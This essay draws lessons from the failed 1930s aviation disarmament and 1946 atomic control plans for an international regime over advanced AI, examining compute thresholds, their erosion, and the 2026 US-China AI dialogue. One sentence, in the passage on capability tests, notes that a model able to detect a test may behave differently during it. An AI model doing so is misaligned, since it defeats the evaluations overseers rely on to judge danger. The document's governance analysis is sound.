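# Lessons from failed arms-control and inspection plans for the international control of advanced AI

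## Two failed attempts at international control, and the question for AI

International control of a technology means binding rules that apply to all states, together with an international body that checks compliance or runs the technology itself. Between 1920 and 1950, governments, scientists and campaigners tried twice to establish it, first for aviation, after the First World War showed that aircraft could bomb cities, and then for atomic energy, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Both attempts failed, and the technologies stayed under national control. Some researchers now propose similar arrangements for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that may follow, and look to the two earlier attempts for precedents.

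*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the atomic case written with AI in mind, uses "international control" to mean effective international regulation of atomic weapons and their underlying science and technology, whether through agreements between states or through an international organisation. Such control could range from a treaty with inspectors to an international body that owns the mines, factories and laboratories.

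Few of the planners wanted a simple ban, because both technologies were dual use, meaning they had peaceful uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. Airliners carried mail and passengers, and atomic energy was expected to provide cheap power. A ban would have eliminated the benefits along with the weapons, so the planners had to find ways to keep the peaceful uses while stopping the dangerous ones. Most of their vocabulary comes from that effort.

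Suppose two rival states agree to scrap their bombers, and each wants evidence that the other is doing it. Verification is any process that supplies such evidence. Some of it needs no cooperation, since a state can photograph its rival's airfields from above. Inspection is verification by outsiders who have access to sites, equipment or records, such as a team that walks into the hangars and counts the aircraft. The two states also have to agree on sequencing, the order in which they disclose what they own, admit the inspectors and break up the aircraft. Sequencing matters because whoever moves first runs a risk until the other follows. Finally, each will insist on reciprocity, the principle that each party's obligations should be matched by comparable obligations on the others. It is hard to decide which obligations are comparable, because giving up a hundred bombers leaves a state that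 had a thousand with nine hundred, and a state that had a hundred with none.

### Aviation, 1918 to 1944

German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. Far more died at the front, but the raids persuaded many Europeans that the next war would begin with the bombing of their capitals. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) links this fear to the rapid progress of aviation in the 1920s and 1930s and to how easily aeroplanes cross borders. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany an air force. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, gave campaigners an organisation to which other countries might hand over their air forces.

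The first schemes came from Britain in the 1920s. According to Zaidi's longer history in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, supporters of the League made aviation part of a wider campaign for disarmament and collective security, the idea that League members would act together against any aggressor. Some schemes called only for far-reaching regulation, while others would have had an international organisation own the aircraft and airfields. In the fullest version, states would surrender their bombers and large airliners and keep only light aircraft. The League would run an airline with the airliners and an air force with the bombers, and the air force would enforce international law and police the arms-control agreements.

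The campaigners thought that bombers under the right control could keep the peace, and they expected the body in charge of them to put down threats by force, which is far from disarmament in the ordinary sense. They also hoped that an international airline would bind countries together through trade and travel. Zaidi argues that this thinking about the aeroplane laid the foundation for the response to the atomic bomb, and much of the 1945 debate resembles the earlier one, with uranium in place of aircraft.

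The campaign reached its peak at the Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932 with delegations from some sixty states. Within days the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed an international force under the League, including bombers, and international control of civil aviation. In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a draft convention with the goal of abolishing military aircraft completely, provided the delegates found an effective way to supervise civil flying. The draft exempted police bombing in "outlying regions", which in practice meant the empire. The delegates never agreed on how to supervise civil flying. In October 1933 Germany, which had been demanding the same rights in armaments as its former enemies, left both the conference and the League. The conference continued into 1934 but produced no treaty, and in March 1935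 Germany revealed an air force it had been building in secret.

During the Second World War, British and American internationalists revived the idea as a way to give the planned United Nations enforcement power, and Zaidi finds it in Article 45 of the UN Charter of 1945. The article is a weaker version, asking member states only to hold national air force contingents ready for joint action. The aircraft would have remained national property, and the article never led to a UN air force.

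A proposal for international control of civil aviation had also failed a few months before. Delegates of 52 states met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944 to settle the rules for flying after the war. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body should own and operate the airlines on the main world routes, but the other delegates rejected the idea. The Chicago Convention opens by recognising that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical and safety standards, but governments and private companies continued to own and run the airlines.

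### Atomic energy, 1944 to 1949

Some physicists saw the political problem before the bomb existed. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the Allied bomb project, expected an arms race after the war. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before its existence could damage relations. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944, wrote a memorandum in July, and met the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, in August. In September Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea and ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities. That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that the American lead would not last, because a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

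After Hiroshima the discussion became public. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the end of 1945 scientists had formed pressure groups for international control, and some officials were considering it as policy. The US government then produced a new plan every couple of months.

In early November 1945, Bush wrote a plan for the secretary of state, James Byrnes, that proposed successive steps, beginning with the exchange of scientific information. On 15 November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada publicly called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In December two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, drafted proposals for Byrnes to take to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow, where the Soviet government agreed to a commission. The UN General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in its first resolution,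 on 24 January 1946. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada.

Byrnes still needed a policy to bring to it, so he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee passed the drafting to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned electricity producer. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied most of the board's ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or manage the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and leave the safe ones to individual nations.

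President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position. Baruch made important changes to the report, above all by demanding punishments that no great power could veto, and submitted the result to UNAEC on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their existing stocks, which only the United States had. On 1 July, while both proposals were under discussion, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

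On 30 December 1946 UNAEC adopted a report that followed the main lines of Baruch's plan. Ten members voted for it and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Commission could only make recommendations. Any action was up to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and a control scheme without the Soviet Union would have had little effect. The Commission went on meeting, reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and suspended its work in July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

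Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch was speaking. On that reading, the last three years of negotiation matter less than the eighteen months before them. Lilienthal came to think the whole approach was mistaken. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, quoted by Zaidi, he said that the size of the bomb had driven him and his colleagues to combine many separate military and diplomatic problems into one, the Atom, and look for a single "Grand Solution" to it. Zaidi thinks Lilienthal remembered the proposals as more uniform than they were, since their supporters had different aims and responded to lobby groups and election-year politics. The two views are compatible, because backers can present a plan as one grand solution while wanting different things from it, though such a coalition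 is probably fragile.

Two cases are a small basis for drawing lessons. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic episode as a single observation in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they prefer to study how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions rather than draw conclusions from the failure itself. They name aviation as the next best analogy. But if Zaidi is right that the atomic planners inherited their ideas from the aviation campaigners, aviation adds less evidence than a fully independent case would. The two episodes are worth studying mainly because so few others resemble them. In the atomic case, great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the one state that had it considered giving up its monopoly.

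### How companies make advanced AI

Whether advanced AI could be placed under international control depends on what there is to count, inspect or own, which in turn depends on how companies make it. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, and a computer adjusts every weight slightly after comparing the predictions with what actually came next, so that later predictions improve. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks. Training runs on specialised AI chips, and only a few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced ones. Developers install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city.

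Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a rule of thumb puts it at about six operations per weight for every word or word-fragment of data. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A good AI chip of the early 2020s has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would finish training the model in a little over seventeen days. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copies them has the model.

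Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of heavy, conspicuous equipment, but the result is a file that weighs nothing. The data centre is somewhat like a uranium enrichment plant, while nuclear weapons have no good equivalent of the file. Bomb material has to be physically removed from the plant, and stealing a kilogram leaves the owner a kilogram short, whereas a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

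### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have moved faster in 2026 than in earlier years, when they made little progress. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks, along with tariff reductions and a longer trade truce.

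Most of the substance on AI dates from September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within those talks. The American side brought a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. When the visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, which may not exist yet.

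The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. The American one establishes a Super Intelligence Dialogue and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas the Chinese one establishes an AI Dialogue and promises the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to adopt the new name, yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. These differences are small, and the substance matches. The incident channel has a larger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other.

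Chinese commentators saw the same gap. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November exchange from an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for the next round. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report and how quickly. They would also set consequences for failing to report, which would make using the channel an obligation rather than a courtesy.

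It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods of testing AI models and create a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. In it, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump lists "super intelligence" among the areas for cooperation. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on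 what the talks should cover next, still described the exchange as due in November. On a generous reading, the leaders' own conversation could count as the exchange. If officials held a separate working session, neither government gave it much publicity.

By the American account, Shenzhen produced one new commitment. Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his full statement. The Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no such agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Competition continued alongside the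 talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The US-China dialogue and incident channel do not amount to international control, because they impose no binding rules, no outside body checks anything, and each government decides what to share. The channel can still be useful in a crisis, and it may be an easy first step that builds a habit of talking. But American officials have said they do not want it to become a first step toward international control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".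 Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes both remarks and adds that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but both are advisory and have no power to inspect or forbid anything. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that on 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for a fair system of global AI governance with the UN in a central role, and said that China would also keep talking to Washington directly. In 1946 the United States had the technological lead and proposed international control, which the Soviet Union, its main rival, resisted. Today the United States is probably ahead in AI and rejects international control outright, while China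 endorses it in terms too general to commit itself to anything.

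## Separating dangerous uses from peaceful ones

An international control scheme must define what it forbids. This is hard for a dual-use technology because the forbidden machine and the permitted one may differ very little. A state that keeps its airliners, for example, also keeps some capacity to bomb. Planners in 1932 and 1946 looked for a physical property that would separate the two. At Geneva in 1932 the main candidate was aircraft weight, and in the atomic plans of 1946 it was the mix of isotopes in reactor fuel. Proposals for AI now use training compute in much the same way.

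### Airliners as bombers

The Allies had already tried to write such a rule for Germany. The Treaty of Versailles allowed the country civil aviation, after a temporary ban on building aircraft, so the Allies needed a way to tell a civil aeroplane from a military one. From 1922 they classed a German aeroplane as military if, among other things, it could fly faster than about 170 kilometres an hour, climb above 4,000 metres or lift more than 600 kilograms. Limits like these restrict airliners as well as bombers. Several German manufacturers moved work to factories abroad, and the Allies dropped the limits in 1926.

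At Geneva the same problem applied to every state. If all states scrapped their bombers and kept their airliners, a government could still fit bomb racks and a release mechanism to an airliner that already carried a ton of passengers and mail across a border. Convertibility is the speed with which a peaceful item can become a weapon. A converted airliner made a poor bomber because it was slow, it had no guns, and its crew had never practised bombing. But a convention that abolished all military aircraft would also abolish the fighters that could shoot it down. Converted airliners would therefore become more useful as states disarmed, and the country with the largest airline would become the strongest air power. Controlling military aircraft therefore seemed to require controlling civil aviation too.

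In June 1932 the technical experts on the conference's Air Commission confirmed the worry. They reported that all air armaments could serve offensive purposes to some extent, and that civil aircraft could serve military ends "in varying degrees", but they did not measure those degrees. In July the conference resolved in principle to abolish bombing from the air, subject to agreement on how to enforce the rule. States would limit military aircraft by number and characteristics, and civil aircraft that exceeded certain limits would come under an international regime, but the delegates did not specify the limits.

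Most proposals for filling the blank used unladen (empty) weight, which is easy to check and roughly tracks how much an aircraft can carry and how far. MacDonald's draft convention of March 1933 set a ceiling of three tonnes for military aeroplanes, with exceptions for troop carriers and flying boats. The Hawker Hart, a light bomber then in British service, weighed little more than one tonne empty and would have stayed legal. The Boeing 247, an American airliner that entered service the same year, weighed about four tonnes. Extending the ceiling to civil aircraft would have banned most new airliners but still allowed light bombers.

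The alternative was to restrict the type of aircraft. The League's preparatory commission had finished a draft convention in December 1930 that would have barred governments from prescribing military features for civil aircraft or preparing them in peacetime to carry weapons. This would have covered a government that ordered bomb racks for its airline, but it would not have limited range, load or reliability, which bombers need and airlines will pay for anyway.

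France would not give up its bombers unless an international body controlled civil aviation. Germany, which had no legal air force but had one of Europe's largest airlines, broadly wanted bombers abolished without international control of its airline. International ownership of the big airliners would have made the exact line between civil and military aircraft matter less, but it raised other objections. If supervising civil aviation proved impossible, MacDonald's draft would have returned the powers to numerical limits, with a permanent commission working out the minimum number of military aircraft each state needed.

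The fear that airliners could be turned into bombers was partly justified. The Junkers Ju 52, Germany's standard airliner, equipped early bomber units of the new German air force and dropped bombs in the Spanish Civil War. But Germany ordered a bomber version from the factory rather than quickly converting the airline's fleet, and within a few years it replaced the Ju 52 with purpose-built bombers. By the late 1930s airliners could not compete with such bombers. That would have been little comfort under a complete ban, because there would have been no purpose-built bombers.

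### Denaturing

The atomic planners thought they might have a better way to separate dangerous uses from peaceful ones than a weight limit. Uranium and plutonium come in several isotopes, forms of an element that differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot. To make a bomb from natural uranium, a state has to concentrate the uranium-235, which took enormous plants in wartime America.

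Denaturing reverses that step. A plant mixes uranium-238 back in until the material will still fuel a reactor but will no longer make a bomb. The word comes from industrial alcohol, which manufacturers spoil with additives so that nobody drinks it. Because the isotopes are chemically alike, a government that wants the bomb material back needs an isotope separation plant. With plutonium, the spoiling isotope is plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted.

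In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, how much nations could do for themselves depended on denaturing. Lilienthal's board considered three activities safe enough to leave to them: research with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on denatured fuel. Without denaturing, national programmes would have kept the tracers and the small reactors but lost atomic power, the benefit most governments cared about. The plan's security depended much less on denaturing, because the Atomic Development Authority would still have made all the fuel.

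The board wrote that a state could remove the denaturant, but only with complex installations and considerable skill. It thought a working bomb made from denatured material was unlikely, and would certainly require a major scientific effort, but did not rule one out. It concluded that the line between safe and dangerous would need constant reconsideration. In April, a group of scientists from the bomb project added that denaturing would in some cases make weapons much less effective rather than impossible, and that no control system could rely on it alone. In June, Baruch told UNAEC that denaturing "seems to have been overestimated by the public as a safety measure".

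Efforts to separate dangerous uses from peaceful ones failed most clearly with plutonium. Bomb designers learned to work with material rich in plutonium-240, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, a fact it disclosed in 1977. Even a bomb that goes off too early can explode with the force of many hundreds of tons of TNT. Inspectors today treat nearly all plutonium as usable in weapons, whatever its mix of isotopes.

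Denaturing worked better for uranium, and a version of the idea survives. Most power reactors run on uranium with under 5% uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants, classes anything under 20% as low-enriched. But a reactor turns some of its uranium-238, the denaturant, into plutonium, which a chemical plant can then extract. Enriching uranium has also become much easier since 1946. Fuel at 4 or 5% has already had about two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade, and modern centrifuges can do the rest in a plant far smaller than the wartime ones. The board had anticipated this kind of change. A treaty that fixed the safe category in 1946 would have needed rewriting within a generation.

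### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how easily a dual-use technology can be controlled depends on its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy.

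When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer monitoring to catch a violation. When the technology is widely used, close monitoring also lets inspectors learn about much that is unrelated to the agreement. Agreement is therefore easiest when the uses are distinct and few. Vaynman and Volpe call the hardest case a dead zone, where the uses are many and hard to tell apart, so states need intrusive inspection but can't accept how much it would reveal.

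They class aircraft as distinguishable but highly integrated. That classification fits the late Cold War, when a 1990 treaty limited combat aircraft in Europe, better than it fits the Geneva conference of 1932. A large airliner of 1932 was hard to distinguish from a potential bomber by their own criteria, especially how quickly one could be converted. The table adds a row for that period.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Spread through forces and economy | Prospect of agreement |
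|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the early 1930s | Poorly, for large machines | Wide and growing | Poor |
| Combat aircraft, late Cold War | Yes | Very wide | Moderate, with limited inspection |
| Fissile material | Poorly | Narrow | Moderate, with intrusive inspection |
| AI | Poorly | Very wide | Very poor |

Inspecting fissile material reveals less about a country's other activities than inspecting AI would, because few activities use fissile material. An inspector who examines a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or shipyards. Military and commercial AI, however, may run on the same chips and even use the same model, and both are spreading into nearly every activity.

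To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms-control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective verification. This is suggestive, but five cases are few, and researchers who rate a technology "high" or "low" usually know how the negotiations ended. Vaynman and Volpe's account of long-range rockets is more persuasive because the technology changed category. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Within a decade, missiles had moved into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

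So distinguishability can change, and governments may be able to improve it by choosing what to regulate. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about controls on military applications of AI, where an inspector would have to work out what a piece of software was for. A limit on training would not require this, because it applies to every large model whatever its purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Several of them compare AI chips to fissile material, as the scarce physical input a regime can control. Critics in the same literature reply that AI is a general-purpose technology and, being digital, hard to detect. Their objection is stronger against controls on finished models than against limits on large-scale training, which still needs a building full of chips.

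### A limit on training compute

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, sorts training runs by size:

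- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs advance approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those files, but it might stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

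The limits are low by current standards. The model in the earlier worked example took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the legal maximum of 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. An owner could keep up to sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, without declaring them and accepting monitoring. Sixteen chips would need a week at their theoretical peak to reach 10²² operations, or about eighteen days at a realistic 40% of it. Reaching 10²⁴ would take them about five years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a cheat would need either years of computing or a hidden data centre.

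Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, while anyone can estimate the number of operations in advance. At Geneva, weight was likewise a measurable stand-in for what people feared. The draft improves on the rules of 1930 in one respect, because it presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so accusers need not prove intent. It also allows exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These may be sensible, but each one brings back the old problem of telling peaceful uses from dangerous ones, because somebody has to decide whether a large "medical" model is really a general one.

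### How the limit erodes

An aircraft's weight and its bomb load stay in rough proportion for some years. The relation between training compute and ability changes much faster, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then a run of *C* operations carried out *t* years from now does the work of

*C* × *g*ᵗ

operations with today's methods. Take a sixfold improvement each year. After two years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations does the work of

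10²⁴ × 6² = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations today. The developer has obeyed the treaty throughout and has a model that would now take 36 times the legal limit. Scher and colleagues use a slower historical estimate of threefold a year, which gives a factor of nine over two years. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. By the estimate they cite, a single invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

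Exempt clusters benefit in the same way. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. After two years of sixfold annual improvement in algorithms, those operations would achieve as much as about 7 × 10²⁴ do today. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could then produce, within a year, a model that the treaty currently forbids.

How long the limit lasts depends on how far it is below the compute used to train the strongest models, and a statement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that this gap is smaller than people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶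 operations to train. A colleague, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far less and that people usually overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Only days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷. With sixfold annual improvement, legal runs of 10²⁴ would need nearly four years to match today's frontier, and runs of 10²⁶ would need about two and a half. With threefold improvement, they would need a little over six years and a little over four, respectively. The rate may also be rising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

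On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The figure covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. If one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and this year's improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a newcomer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. That is a fair correction. Such a run still takes a large data centre, which makes a treaty workable for now, but the compute needed keeps falling.

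Erosion may also be slower for small runs, because many innovations help little at low compute and more as training grows (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. The experiment covered only the first stage of training and scored the models on fairly easy questions, so it may miss a good deal of progress. Still, a rate measured at the frontier probably overstates how fast a small hidden cluster gains on the frontier, so the sixfold example is closer to a bad case than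 to a forecast.

### What it costs to keep the line in place

The obvious response to erosion is to lower the thresholds. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by the governing council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. To offset two years of progress at sixfold a year, the ban threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the monitoring threshold to 2.8 × 10²⁰, which sixteen H100s reach in about twelve hours. Many university laboratories would then need permission for routine work. If the ban threshold kept falling sixfold a year, in less than four years it would reach the amount of computation one good gaming graphics card can do in a year.

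Opposition would start long before that. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's objection to a much milder proposal, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in American safety legislation. He argued that compliance costs would burden smaller developers and favour the richest laboratories. The draft treaty's ban starts at a threshold ten times lower. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be wrong in any case, which is their main reason for wanting to slow the erosion.

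The draft treaty would control or ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, spreads it across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications would remain unrestricted. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques. The draft also covers methods of data selection, as it must if most of the gains come from data, as Patel and Han found. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

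Limiting research keeps the threshold useful for longer, but not permanently. If secret or accidental progress continued at 1.5-fold a year, then after ten years a legal training run could achieve what would have taken a run 58 times larger at the start, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. The restrictions also require a line between permitted and banned research. Almost any improvement in how a model learns chemistry might help it learn other things, and a government that polices the difference has to watch what scientists think about, which is more intrusive than weighing aeroplanes. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. The draft mostly leaves the use of existing models unrestricted because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment looks weaker in December 2026, but controls on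 use would be far more invasive than controls on training.

Capability tests would measure the danger more directly than the size of a training run does. Regulators could permit a run of any size as long as the resulting model stayed below an agreed level of skill at, say, designing weapons. But by the time the finished model is tested, a dangerous model may already exist, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Developers could also test at intervals during training and stop early, which would help if abilities grew smoothly.

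In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a proposal that fits this approach. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a stronger model. More efficient training methods weaken a compute threshold but not a loss limit, because a model that reaches the forbidden loss with fewer operations is still forbidden. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, including that it takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could respect the limit and put all its effort into that stage.

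In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities, with independent auditors checking the accounts. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. The cap would count failed experiments as well as finished models, so it would slow the search for better methods, whereas a limit on individual training runs would not. But the auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, which is hard for work such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, because it is safety research that also improves the product.

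## Inspecting national programmes or putting them under international ownership

It is hard for an auditor to judge what an experiment is for, and the atomic planners of 1946 tried to avoid that problem by changing who could do the work. If governments and companies keep a dangerous technology, an international body has to inspect them and judge whether each use is peaceful. If that body owns the technology, its inspectors can treat anyone else's plant as a violation, whatever its purpose. But states and private owners then have to hand over something valuable to an organisation that does not exist yet. Aviation campaigners had already asked for such a transfer in the early 1930s.

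### An air fleet for the League

The most complete scheme from a major government combined inspection with ownership. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (14 November 1932), France proposed reducing the armies of continental Europe to short-service forces without heavy guns or powerful tanks. Investigators would check them at least once a year. Each state would keep some of the forbidden equipment for a small specialised unit, held ready for the League, and store the rest under international supervision. A state defending itself against attack could take back both the unit and the stored equipment.

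France wanted stricter rules for aircraft. A European Air Transport Union would manage public air transport across the continent and guard against military use of the airliners. States would give up their bombers but keep ordinary air units, with weaker machines than those of the specialised units reserved for the League. The League would also have a permanent air force, equipped with the surrendered bombers and staffed by volunteers of different nationalities under a quota. The French delegation called the plan an indivisible whole, but admitted that it would be unworkable unless the powers outside the European system agreed to back it.

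Spain also submitted a plan, noted in *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010), a history of British enthusiasm for an international air force. Salvador de Madariaga, representing Spain, wanted states to give up military aviation altogether and put civil aviation under international management.

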